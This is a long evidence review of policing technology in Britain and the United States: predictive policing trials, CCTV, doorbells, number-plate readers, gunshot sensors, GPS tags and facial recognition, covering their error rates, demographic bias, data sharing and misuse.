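
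London had 97 homicides in 2025, the fewest since 2014. The Independent's *London's homicide rates hit record low* reports that the Commissioner partly credited live facial recognition, along with more arrests and action against dangerous criminals. He may be right, but a citywide total can't show how much each of these contributed.

### What happened when police tested crime prediction

Crime prediction has had better trials than live facial recognition, though most are more than ten years old. Anthony Braga and colleagues reviewed 65 studies in 2019 and found that extra policing in hotspots reduces crime by a modest amount. A force can find its hotspots with a simple map of past offences, so prediction software is only worth paying for if it does better than the map. Trials therefore have to compare the software with the map, which is harder than testing whether patrols reduce crime.

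In Shreveport, Louisiana, the research organisation RAND ran a seven-month randomised trial in 2012. Three police districts received monthly forecasts of which 400-foot squares were likely to have property crime, while three others kept using conventional hotspot maps. Priscillia Hunt and colleagues reported in 2014 that property crime did not differ significantly between the two groups. With six districts, the trial could have detected only a large effect, and commanders in the forecast districts differed in how far they followed the plan. The trial therefore provides no support for prediction and only weak evidence against it.

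The best evidence that crime prediction prevents crime is a trial in Los Angeles. George Mohler and colleagues (2015) tested the model behind PredPol, which assumes that each offence temporarily raises the risk of others nearby, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. In three police divisions, officers received a map each shift with 20 boxes to patrol, each 150 metres square. The boxes came from the software on some days and from a crime analyst on others, chosen at random. In tests in Los Angeles and Kent, the software's boxes contained between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' boxes. Patrols of the software's boxes were associated with a 7.4% fall in crime, about four offences a week in each division, while patrols of the analysts' boxes were associated with no significant fall.

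There are two reasons for caution about the 7.4% estimate. Some of the researchers had founded PredPol or held shares in it. The estimate also depends on how much time officers spent in the boxes, which was not randomly assigned, although the maps were. Officers may have patrolled more on days when there was less crime anyway, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this.

Chicago's police tried to predict who would be involved in gun violence rather than where it would happen. In 2013 they listed the 426 people they estimated to be at highest risk, using links such as arrests alongside someone who was later killed. Jessica Saunders and colleagues at RAND (2016) compared them with similar people who were not on the list, which puts the study at about level 3 or 4. People on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested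 for a shooting. Officers had received little guidance on what to do with the names, and may have used them as a list of suspects. Only three of the 405 people killed in the city over the following year were on the list.

Some later evidence is only about accuracy. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that the same software had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018, and fewer than 100 matched a reported crime. Successful patrols would lower that number by preventing predicted crimes, but the police there said they had hardly used the predictions, so patrols can't explain the low number.

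### How police records shape the next prediction

Prediction software is trained on recorded crime, which depends partly on where officers have patrolled. In an invented example, two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug offences a month, but police have recorded 30 in the first and 20 in the second because they patrolled the first more. The software directs the only patrol to the first, where officers record another 30 offences. Nobody patrols the second, so its total stays at 20. With 60 records against 20, the software now predicts a wider gap and directs the patrol to the first neighbourhood again. If this continues, the software will never have the data to show that the two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug crime.

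Crime prediction can create a feedback loop, in which police record more crime where they patrol more, and the software then sends them back to the same places. Danielle Ensign and colleagues (2018) showed mathematically that patrols can keep concentrating in one area even when the true crime rates are equal, and that giving less weight to offences found in heavily patrolled places can correct this. Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) ran a PredPol-style model on drug records from Oakland, California. It would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates.

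The loop is strongest for offences that officers find themselves, such as drug possession, and weaker for burglary, which victims usually report. It could arise in London, where the pattern of stop and search follows economic inequality and the size of minority populations, according to research cited in *A scalable Bayesian double machine learning framework* (2025). Evidence from actual use is more mixed than evidence from simulations. Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, and colleagues (2018) re-examined the Los Angeles trial and found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between days when officers used the software's map and days when they used an analyst's. But the analysts worked from the same police records as the software, so both maps could share the same bias.

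Facial recognition could produce a similar loop. The Met chose Croydon partly because earlier deployments there had been successful, and each new arrest strengthens the case for returning. Officers also record new offences when they check people's conditions and find breaches. Better detection would therefore make some crime appear to rise, which would count against the Met in an evaluation.

### What forces have dropped, renamed or revived

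Chicago stopped using its list in 2019. By then a later version had given scores to several hundred thousand people. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing pandemic budget cuts. A year earlier, the police department's inspector general had been unable to tell from its data whether the software worked. PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, took on some of Geolitica's staff and technology and sells its own software for directing patrols.

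Crime prediction has continued in Britain. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) found that 32 police forces had used tools that predict where crime is likely, and 11 had used tools that predict who is likely to offend. The Ministry of Justice had a "homicide prediction project" that used police and probation data to look for people likely to kill. The ministry had renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment" by the time Statewatch revealed it in April 2025. The ministry said the project was for research only.

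Ministers are openly backing place-based prediction again. In August 2025 the government announced £4 million for the first stage of an AI crime map of England and Wales, with prototypes due by April 2026 and a working system by 2030. The map is meant to combine data from police, councils and social services to show where crimes such as knife attacks are likely. Data from outside the police could weaken the feedback loop, although residents' complaints to councils have their own biases. If the map reaches forces in stages, ministers could run a level 5 trial for little extra money by drawing lots to decide which forces get it first.

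## Do doorbells, number-plate readers, gunshot sensors and tags prevent crime?

Connected devices can reduce crime by deterring offenders who fear arrest, bringing officers to the scene sooner, helping them identify the culprit, or leading them to stolen property. The last two happen after the crime, so they prevent crime only indirectly, by getting repeat offenders locked up or making theft less profitable. A device can therefore be very useful to detectives without reducing crime.

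### Public cameras

Researchers have studied ordinary CCTV far more than any other connected device. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 evaluations from 40 years. Crime fell by about 13% relative to comparison areas without cameras. It fell by 37% in car parks and 12% in residential areas, but the cameras had no significant effect on violence. They worked better when someone watched the screens and when police combined them with other measures, such as better lighting. The reviewers advised aiming cameras at vehicle and property crime and not relying on them alone.

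A smaller review, Gustav Alexandrie's *Surveillance cameras and crime* (2017), found that crime fell by 24–28% in city streets and urban underground stations with cameras, but found no benefit in car parks. It covered only randomised trials and natural experiments, in which something outside the researchers' control decides which places get cameras. Many car parks in the larger review got lighting, fences or guards along with cameras, which may explain much of the 37% fall in crime there.

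There is better evidence that cameras help solve crimes. Matthew Ashby (2017) examined about 250,000 offences on British railways and found that investigators had useful footage in 29% of them. Cases with useful footage were more likely to be solved for almost every type of crime. Railways have more cameras than most places, so useful footage is probably less common for crimes on an ordinary street.

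### Doorbells and home sensors

A video doorbell starts recording when somebody presses it or moves in front of it, then sends the clip to the company's servers and an alert to the owner's phone. A burglar may see the camera and go elsewhere, or the doorbell may record his face, which gives police a picture of him.

No good study shows that doorbells prevent burglary. Ring, the Amazon-owned company that dominates the American market, said burglaries fell by 55% in a Los Angeles neighbourhood after it gave doorbells to about a tenth of the homes. MIT Technology Review (2018) could not reproduce the figure from police data. It also found that burglaries fell more in the neighbourhood without the doorbells in a second Ring trial in Utah.

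Burglary is too rare for small trials to show whether doorbells prevent it. About one household in 100 in England and Wales is burgled each year. In a year-long trial with 5,000 homes in each group, the homes without doorbells would have about 50 burglaries. If doorbells prevented a fifth of burglaries, the homes with them would have about 40, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. Detecting an effect of that size reliably would take roughly 35,000 homes in each group.

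Nick Tilley and colleagues (2015) found in the Crime Survey for England and Wales that homes with only a burglar alarm had a higher risk of burglary than homes with no security. This may be because people in risky places are more likely to fit alarms, or because an alarm suggests that there is something worth stealing. The same research group found that locks and lights together gave much better protection.

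Doorbell footage doesn't always help detectives much either. NBC News asked 40 American police departments in 2020 what Ring footage had achieved, and 13 said it had led to no arrests. Many of the others had not kept count.

### Number-plate readers

A number-plate reader checks passing plates against a list of wanted vehicles and stores each reading so that investigators can later find out where a car went. Britain's national system receives tens of millions of readings a day and keeps them for up to a year.

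The randomised trials tested number-plate readers mounted on patrol cars, and neither found that the readers cut theft. In *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots*, a trial led by Cynthia Lum, police sent reader patrols to 15 of 30 hotspots chosen at random, and the patrols had no detectable deterrent effect. In *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona*, officers with readers scanned eight times as many plates as officers checking by hand, recovered more stolen cars and made more arrests. But theft did not fall after the reader patrols, while it fell for two weeks after the manual checks.

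Most new number-plate readers are fixed to poles and work all day, unlike earlier ones. Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams published the first rigorous study of these networks in the United States in 2026. According to their account in City Journal, they compared monthly crime figures from 216 police agencies that had bought readers from one vendor with those from about 1,800 similar agencies. In the year after the first camera went live, vehicle theft fell by about 11% relative to the comparison agencies, and other property crime did not fall as much.

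The main doubt is whether other police work explains the result. Arrests for vehicle theft began to rise some months before the cameras went live, which suggests that many departments bought them as part of a wider campaign against car thieves. Such a campaign could cut car theft without affecting other property crime, so comparing the two types of crime cannot rule out this explanation. However, an estimate for the first year may miss some of the benefit, because agencies probably added more cameras later.

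Arrests alone are unlikely to explain an 11% fall in theft. American police solved 8.2% of vehicle thefts by arrest in 2023. Mourtgos and Adams found that the rate rose by about 16% after the cameras arrived. A rise of that size would take the national rate to about 9.5%, or roughly one more arrest for every 75 thefts. Thieves were probably also reacting to the cameras themselves, or to the campaign around them.

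*Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, a critique from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, describes the study as an advance on earlier work but far from conclusive. It reports 3,108 comparison areas, not 1,800, perhaps because it counts a wider sample. Flock Safety, the largest American supplier, provided the installation dates. In *Independent study*, the company says it neither paid for the research nor influenced the findings.

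Other studies of fixed cameras are harder to interpret. In Charlotte, North Carolina, police solved more car thefts and robberies in areas with the most number-plate readers, but the gain was no longer distinguishable from chance once researchers allowed for differences between cases. Shjarback and Sarkos (2025), in *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader*, found that shootings and property crime fell in Atlantic City after the network grew, but the city had started another anti-crime programme in the same month. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing*, reviewed many such tests and concluded that results depend heavily on how a force uses the readers.

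Britain has had a national network of number-plate readers for much longer but has no comparable study of whether it prevents crime. Early British evaluations counted arrests officers made after an alert. Those counts are evidence of detection, but they provide little evidence about theft by people who fit plates copied from another car.

### Gunshot sensors

Acoustic sensors on rooftops and lamp posts pick up loud bangs, and software estimates where a sound came from by comparing when it reached each sensor. Staff or software then classify the sound and alert the police if it appears to be gunfire. Many people who hear shots never report them, so sensors could bring officers and ambulances sooner and help police find cartridge cases.

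The largest evaluation of gunshot sensors, *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024), covers ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City. It used more than 15 years of data to compare areas with sensors to closely matched areas without them. Police reached gunfire faster, but gun violence did not fall and police did not solve more cases. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of the study describes this as a procedural benefit but not a preventive one. Residents' calls about shots fell in Kansas City but not in Chicago. This may mean there was less gunfire in Kansas City, or that people stopped calling because they knew the sensors would alert police.

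Alerts also take officers' time. According to *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City*, an article by Eric Piza, officers in Kansas City were 15% more likely to class a ShotSpotter alert as unfounded than a 911 call. Chicago's inspector general found in 2021 that about 9% of alerts there led to evidence of a gun crime. Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares (2024) estimated that Chicago officers took nearly two minutes longer to reach people who made urgent 911 calls about other things after the sensors arrived, because officers were out checking alerts.

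The best argument for gunshot sensors is that they may save lives by getting help to victims sooner. The University of Chicago Crime Lab estimated in 2024 that they might save around 85 lives a year in Chicago. If that is right, the sensors could be worth their price even if they prevent no shootings, but the estimate depends on a small difference in survival that is difficult to measure.

Chicago switched off its gunshot sensors in September 2024, and Piza wrote in Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* that the research supported cancelling the contract. New York renewed its own contract for three years that December, although the city comptroller had found that only 13% of alerts in the months he sampled were confirmed shootings. The case for the sensors is weaker still in Britain, where gunfire is so rare that false alarms would probably far outnumber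 real shots.

### Tags on people and trackers on goods

The strongest British evidence on any of these devices is about GPS ankle tags for people leaving prison. Since 2021, in 19 police areas, people released after serving a sentence of a year or more for theft, burglary or robbery have had to wear a tag for up to 12 months. Software compares their movements with the time and place of reported thefts and robberies, and alerts police when a tagged person was nearby.

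The Ministry of Justice's *Impact Evaluation of the Acquisitive Crime Electronic Monitoring Project* (Sinclair and McAlonan, 2025) compared 500 tagged men with 1,208 similar men released in areas without the scheme. Within a year, 26.2% of the tagged men had committed a proven reoffence, against 33.2% of the others. The true difference is probably between two and 12 percentage points. Tagged men averaged 0.69 proven reoffences each, compared with 1.04 for the others. If the result holds for everyone in the scheme up to March 2024, the scheme prevented roughly 1,200 proven reoffences.

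The tags appear to work by deterrence. Fewer than 1% of searches produced an alert, and almost 1% of alerts led to a charge. By the end of 2024, alerts had led to about 240 charges and 160 convictions, some of which police would have secured with other evidence. The alerts may have helped more by clearing people. Sinclair and McAlonan estimate that forces made about 16,000 fewer arrests because location data ruled suspects out early. The estimate is shaky because it uses a pandemic year as its baseline and arrest trends already differed between the two sets of areas it compares.

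The analysis may make the tags look more effective than they were. The ministry left out men who got their tag more than 14 days after release, often because they had nowhere to live. It could not use the same filter to remove homeless men from the untagged group, which had no tag dates, and homeless men are more likely to reoffend. Matching the two groups on other characteristics may have corrected some of this bias, but probably not all.

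Probation and prison staff spent about 140,000 hours on the tagging scheme, or roughly 117 hours for each proven reoffence prevented. Many thefts never lead to a conviction, so the tags may have prevented more crime than the number of proven reoffences suggests.

Earlier research is mixed. Jyoti Belur and colleagues (2020) pooled studies from several countries and found that GPS tags had no significant effect on reoffending overall, but that electronic monitoring had a large effect among sex offenders. The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC, 2025) also found significantly less reoffending in London's pilot with domestic abusers, though it calls its analysis indicative.

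The best evidence on tracked goods comes from cars. LoJack is a hidden radio transmitter that police can follow after a theft. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt (1998) estimated that in large American cities every three cars fitted with LoJack prevented about one theft a year. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had it, so it protected the others too. In Mexico, Ford fitted LoJack to certain models in certain states and advertised that it had done so. Marco Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) found that thefts of those models roughly halved there but rose in neighbouring states where the same models had no transmitter. Telling thieves which cars have trackers can therefore push theft elsewhere.

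Nobody has run a comparable study of the tags people now put in bags and on bicycles. Location tracking can help detectives. On Christmas Eve 2024 a Londoner tracked her stolen iPhone to a warehouse near Heathrow, where it was in a box with hundreds of others bound for Hong Kong. The Metropolitan Police later made arrests over a suspected smuggling network. But a location helps only if officers are free to go there, and it may narrow the search only to a block of flats.

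### How police get the data

Police reach footage and location data by several routes, which differ in how much the owner controls:

- **Their own cameras.** Police or council staff watch the feeds in a control room and can go back through the recordings.
- **Requests to residents.** Officers knock on doors after a crime or send a link for uploading clips. The owner can refuse, though a court can order disclosure.
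- **Registries.** Owners tell police where their cameras are. This gives officers a map of whom to ask, but no footage.
- **Company platforms.** Police ask for clips through the manufacturer's app, or get them from the company itself.
- **Live feeds.** Shops, schools or landlords connect their cameras to a police control centre, which can watch without asking each time.

Ring stopped letting American police request footage through its neighbourhood app in January 2024, then brought requests back in 2025 through the body-camera company Axon. Ring and Flock also planned to link their systems but abandoned the plan in February 2026 after a public backlash. Camera owners can ignore police requests, but Amazon, which owns Ring, has admitted handing over footage without consent in emergencies 11 times in the first half of 2022.

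People recorded by a doorbell camera have less say over the footage than its owner. In 2021 a judge in Oxford ruled that a man had broken data protection law by recording his neighbour with cameras and a doorbell. The judge objected particularly to microphones that could pick up conversations well beyond the man's property.

### A private camera network in New Orleans

Project NOLA, a New Orleans nonprofit founded in 2009 by former officer Bryan Lagarde, carries out surveillance that the police have no legal authority to do themselves. Home and business owners pay for cameras that join its network of more than 5,000, with fees from $20 a month according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. WBHM's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* reports that about 200 of the cameras run live facial recognition with a watchlist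 of around 250 people. Some of these people are wanted by the authorities, and Lagarde added others himself because he believed they were involved in serious crime.

A 2022 New Orleans ordinance allowed police to use facial recognition only for specified violent crimes, and only through trained examiners at a state centre. But from 2023, officers who installed Project NOLA's app got phone alerts when its cameras spotted someone on a watchlist, according to The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025). The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the alerts in April 2025, shortly before the Washington Post revealed them. A proposal to authorise the arrangement then stalled in the city council.

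The suspension does not seem to have ended the cooperation. In *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, Jay Stanley (2026) of the American Civil Liberties Union describes emails showing that officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects in November 2025. When a researcher complained, the police department replied that asking Project NOLA for a search did not count as using facial recognition. Lagarde says he requires a case number for every police request and also sends the department unsolicited tips.

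Nobody has compared the streets under the network's cameras with similar streets elsewhere. Supporters credit the network with a steep fall in the city's crime, but murder also fell sharply across the United States over the same years. The network has contributed to dozens of arrests, which is evidence that it helps police find people. Lagarde argues that it is more accountable than a government system because owners can unplug their cameras. That protects the owners but not people walking past, who also cannot vote Lagarde out.

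Police in San Francisco and Austin got around their cities' limits on face searches by asking neighbouring agencies to run them. The Marshall Project also describes Track, Veritone software that follows people by build, hair and clothing, and so falls outside most facial recognition laws.

### What happens to number-plate data

Number-plate networks raise the same problem on a larger scale, because a police department that installs readers may end up sharing its residents' movements with thousands of others. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters* reports that agencies commonly search networks nationwide, even when they have no reason to think a car has left the area. Some searches targeted protests and known activist groups.

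Immigration enforcement has become the most disputed use of number-plate readers. Federal agents without direct access to the data can ask a local officer to run a search. *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* (Wilkins, 2026) describes thousands of searches made this way. Flock's filters on words such as "immigration" did little to stop them, and officers had entered "hehehe" and "LOL" as the reason for a search. Flock says it is the only major supplier of plate readers without a contract with the Department of Homeland Security, but that does not prevent access through local police. In 2025, an official audit in Illinois found that the state's data was reaching immigration agents in breach of state law. Some cities have cancelled their contracts, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026).

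Officers also misuse the data for personal reasons. The Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026) had counted more than 140 cases of abuse by August 2026, including stalking and wrongful stops. One Georgia police chief looked up his former girlfriend's plate about 600 times. Flock now sells a tool that flags suspicious searches to supervisors, and one Georgia department fired five officers after using it. But supervisors can misuse the data too, and some searches are hard to audit. In one Missouri city, officers gave a single word as the reason for 85% of searches. Mourtgos and Adams, the former police officers who conducted the vehicle theft study, want outside auditors with the power to cut off access.

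Keeping data for less time would limit the damage and might not reduce prevention much. A plate reader can flag a stolen car as it passes without storing everyone else's plates. Stored data lets police reconstruct movements later, which helps solve other crimes. *Police use of AI in New York* (2026) describes a state bill that would require agencies to delete plate data within 48 hours, with exceptions. The vehicle theft study did not separate the effect of alerts from that of searches of stored data, so it is unknown how much of the 11% would remain under such a limit.

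### Devices that help burglars

Intruders may also be able to watch cameras that police or owners can watch remotely. In December 2025 Benn Jordan, a musician who investigates surveillance technology, found at least 70 Flock cameras that anyone on the internet could access without a password, according to Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast*. Many were designed to follow people, and the footage included children in parks. In New Orleans, the researcher who obtained the police emails told Stanley that most Project NOLA cameras had predictable passwords. In Britain, Sheffield City Council left 8.6 million number-plate records on an unprotected web page in 2020.

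Home devices have had similar failures. The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2023 that hackers had broken into the accounts of about 55,000 Ring customers, often with passwords stolen from other websites, and in some cases had used the cameras to harass people. Ring employees had also watched customers' private videos. A burglar with access to such an account could see when a house is empty and where its cameras point.

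There is little sign that burglars often go to this trouble, and jamming is simpler because it needs no password. Many doorbells and sensors send everything over Wi-Fi, so a cheap radio jammer can stop the clip from leaving the house. Police in Edina, Minnesota, suspected in 2024 that thieves had used jammers in nine burglaries. A camera that also records to a memory card inside the house, or connects by cable, would still have the footage. Since April 2024, UK law has barred manufacturers from selling connected devices with a shared default password such as "admin", but it does not cover jamming or passwords that owners reuse.

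## How often is police facial recognition wrong, and for whom?

Police and campaigners quote very different error rates for the same facial recognition system, and both can be right because they divide the number of mistakes by different totals.

Suppose a van scans 10,000 faces in a day, and 20 of them belong to people on the watchlist. The system alerts officers to 18 of those 20, and to two people it has mistaken for someone on the list. The two false alerts are 0.02% of the faces scanned, or one in 5,000, but 10% of the alerts. Both figures are accurate, so the police can cite the first and a critic the second. A detective may care more that the system missed two people on the watchlist.

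If police park the van on a street where only two wanted people walk past, the system will probably spot them both. It will also make about two false alerts, because the crowd of other people is as large as before. Half the alerts are now wrong, even though the error rate per face hasn't changed. Statisticians call the share of wanted people in the crowd the base rate. When it is low, even a very accurate system can produce as many wrong alerts as right ones.

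For searches of stored images, testers report two rates. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that wrongly return a match. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person. Neither rate is the chance that a particular match is correct, which again depends on how many of the people police search for are in the database.

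### The test of the national database

In December 2025 the Home Office published a test of the Cognitec software that police forces use to search the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, ran the test, and its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) sets out the design. The testers had photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. They put one custody-style picture of each volunteer among about 180,000 real custody images, which were divided equally among Asian, Black and white women and men. They then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in this database and 3,914 for volunteers whose picture they had left out.

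When the right person was in the database, the software ranked them first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But when the person is not in the database, the software still returns the most similar strangers unless police set a threshold, a minimum similarity score for a match. Its error rate in use therefore depends on where they set that threshold.

| Threshold | Right person returned | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
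|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the software would return a false match in fewer than one of every 1,000 searches, on average, for white people who are not in the database. The figure is 40 for Asian people and 55 for Black people. Among Black people, it is 99 for women but only four for men, so the problem at this setting mostly affects Black women and Asian people of both sexes. Younger adults also fared worse than people over 42.

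A match can be much less likely to be right than these rates suggest. If police searched for 1,000 Black women, only 100 of whom were in the database, the software would return the right woman in about 99 searches and only wrong women in about 89.

Some of these figures are uncertain. The test included 60 Black women, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The rate for white people probably comes from a single false match in some 1,600 searches. One more error could therefore halve ratios such as the "almost 100 times" that Wilding and Boffey report for Black women compared with white women. But the gap itself is far too large to be due to chance.

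The risk of a false match falls on the stranger whose custody photograph appears on the list, who is usually of the same sex and ethnic group as the person in the picture. The error does no direct harm to the person in the picture, whom police still haven't identified.

The real database holds about 19 million images, roughly a hundred times as many as the test, so it contains far more strangers who might resemble the person in the picture. False matches at any given threshold should therefore be more common than in the test. But most of the extra images are probably of white men, who make up about 69% of the arrests in the laboratory's figures. Their false positive rate should rise the most, so the gap between groups may be narrower in practice.

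Poor pictures tend to lower the scores of true matches. The volunteers' photographs were sharp and mostly well posed, but a still from a street camera may be neither, so a threshold that misses few true matches in a laboratory may miss many in police use. Custody photographs can also be poor. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that Scotland's biometrics commissioner found a "sizeable portion" of those taken there between 2019 and 2024 unusable for facial recognition.

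### The threshold that went up and came down

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to use a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained about losing investigative leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%, according to council documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained.

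The Home Office and the council refused to tell them which threshold forces were using. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that, at the police's own setting, the software succeeds over 99% of the time when the right person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the success rate was already down to 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85, which strongly suggests that forces were using 0.8 or lower. They were therefore probably working at a setting where the differences between groups were large.

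The dispute is about how useful the lost leads were. The higher threshold removed about 420 possible matches per 1,000 searches. In the laboratory, going all the way from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only seven true matches in every 100. Most of the lost leads may have been false, in which case forces lost little, or true matches may score much lower with real pictures, in which case they lost a lot. Probably both are partly true. The police could find out by taking cases they have since solved and rerunning the searches at both thresholds, but they don't seem to have published such a test.

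DESIblitz reported that the police chiefs' lead for the database defended the reversal as a way to protect the public from people who could cause harm. The lead said the council had also reissued training and guidance, and was confident that existing safeguards dealt with the bias. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Met's facial recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. The police case is reasonable if trained staff reliably reject incorrect matches, but the laboratory tested only the software.

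Regulators objected more to the secrecy than to the error rates. Ministers knew of the bias in October 2024 and had the final report in April 2025, according to a written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of it only the week before publishing its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), in which deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called the delay disappointing. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (2025) said police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place" and that the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design".

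The Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces, to investigate, including whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectors reported on 11 November 2026 that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026). Some users had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, and some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence.

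Forces ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, up from 56% in 2024, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's article on the inspection. The two figures may count different things, but a stricter threshold would lower the share. CaraComp adds that officers don't always log their searches. The police chiefs' documents recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches up to November 2025, but that is less reassuring if some searches weren't logged.

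### The replacement

The test used software that Cognitec released in 2020 and has since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In American government tests, Cognitec's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group it did worst on, fell from 1.9% for a 2018 version to 0.5% for one submitted in 2024. Keeping the software up to date would probably have removed some of the bias.

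The Home Office has instead bought an algorithm from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and photographs. At thresholds between 3052 and 3981, on Idemia's own scale, the software found the right person whenever they were present and returned nobody when they were absent, so no group had a higher error rate than another.

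Differences reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2010, which gave false matches in 5% of searches, people in their twenties had about three times the false match rate of people over 42, but ethnic differences in false matches were not statistically significant. At a very strict threshold of 7727, the software missed 7.5% of Black people and 2.6% of Asian people.

This is much better than the old software, but a true rate of about one false match in 1,300 searches could also produce no false matches in 3,914. At 25,000 searches a month, that rate would mean up to 19 false matches a month. The range of safe thresholds will probably be narrower with blurred stills and a database a hundred times larger. If it is, forces will again have to choose between more leads and fewer errors.

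In December 2025 the Home Office expected to try the new algorithm in live policing early in 2026. This November it said that forces will be able to roll the algorithm out from next year, and described it as "without bias". That description fairly summarises the laboratory result at the right threshold, but there seem to be no published results yet from police pictures.

### Live cameras under test

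Live facial recognition has to be tested on people walking among crowds in daylight. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested the NEC software that the Met and South Wales Police use by sending volunteers past the cameras at five real deployments in 2022. At a threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. With 10,000 people on the watchlist, it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. At lower thresholds, it wrongly flagged Black people significantly more often than others.

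The National Physical Laboratory has since tested a rival product on the same footage, with very similar results (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*, 2026). At a threshold of 55, the system again found 89% of people on the watchlist. It wrongly flagged one passer-by in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000, and one in 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800.

Watchlist size has this effect because the software compares each passing face with every image on the list. A list ten times as long creates ten times as many chances of an accidental resemblance, but hardly changes the chance of recognising somebody who is on it. As long as errors are rare, the false alert rate is therefore roughly proportional to the length of the list. Alerts needn't become less reliable if the added people are likely to be in that street, because correct alerts will rise as well.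 Adding people who probably live elsewhere mostly produces more false alerts.

At a threshold of 55, Corsight's errors did not differ significantly between groups, but there were hardly any errors to compare. Only three volunteers triggered a false alert against a list of 180,000 images, and the laboratory calculated the rates for shorter lists by scaling down that result. At 50, the differences between groups were significant. With 18,000 images on the watchlist, lowering the threshold from 55 to 50 pushed the worst-affected group above one false alert per 1,000 people, the limit that the College of Policing suggests for most deployments.

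Conditions also made a difference. The system recognised 93% of the volunteers on one day at Piccadilly Circus and 84% on another in Oxford Street. All the filming took place on bright days, and volunteers were told not to look down at their phones, so the 89% figure may be too high for a dark, wet evening.

Essex Police paused its facial recognition deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Campaigners had noticed that the force's stated threshold, "0.6 or above", came from the test of NEC's software, although Essex uses Corsight's, as Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause* explains. Each supplier has its own scoring scale, so a threshold that is safe for one product may not be safe for another. The ICO later audited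 five forces and made 107 recommendations. Its advice to all forces includes checking their systems for accuracy and bias, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

### What the Met's low figures mean

The Met's error rates on the street are much lower than those in the laboratory. According to its annual report, the Met scanned just over three million faces in the year to September 2025 and received 2,077 alerts, ten of which it classed as false. That is about one false alert per 315,000 faces, or one in 208 alerts. The main reason is probably that the Met uses a stricter threshold, 0.64, at which the laboratory's volunteers triggered no false alerts.

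Eight of those ten false alerts were for Black people. Ten is a small number, but chance is an unlikely explanation unless Black people made up a very large share of the crowd. If a quarter of the people scanned were Black, chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in 1,000 times. The software may still be less accurate for Black faces at this setting. Or the watchlists may have contained many Black people, which would give Black passers-by more images to resemble even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

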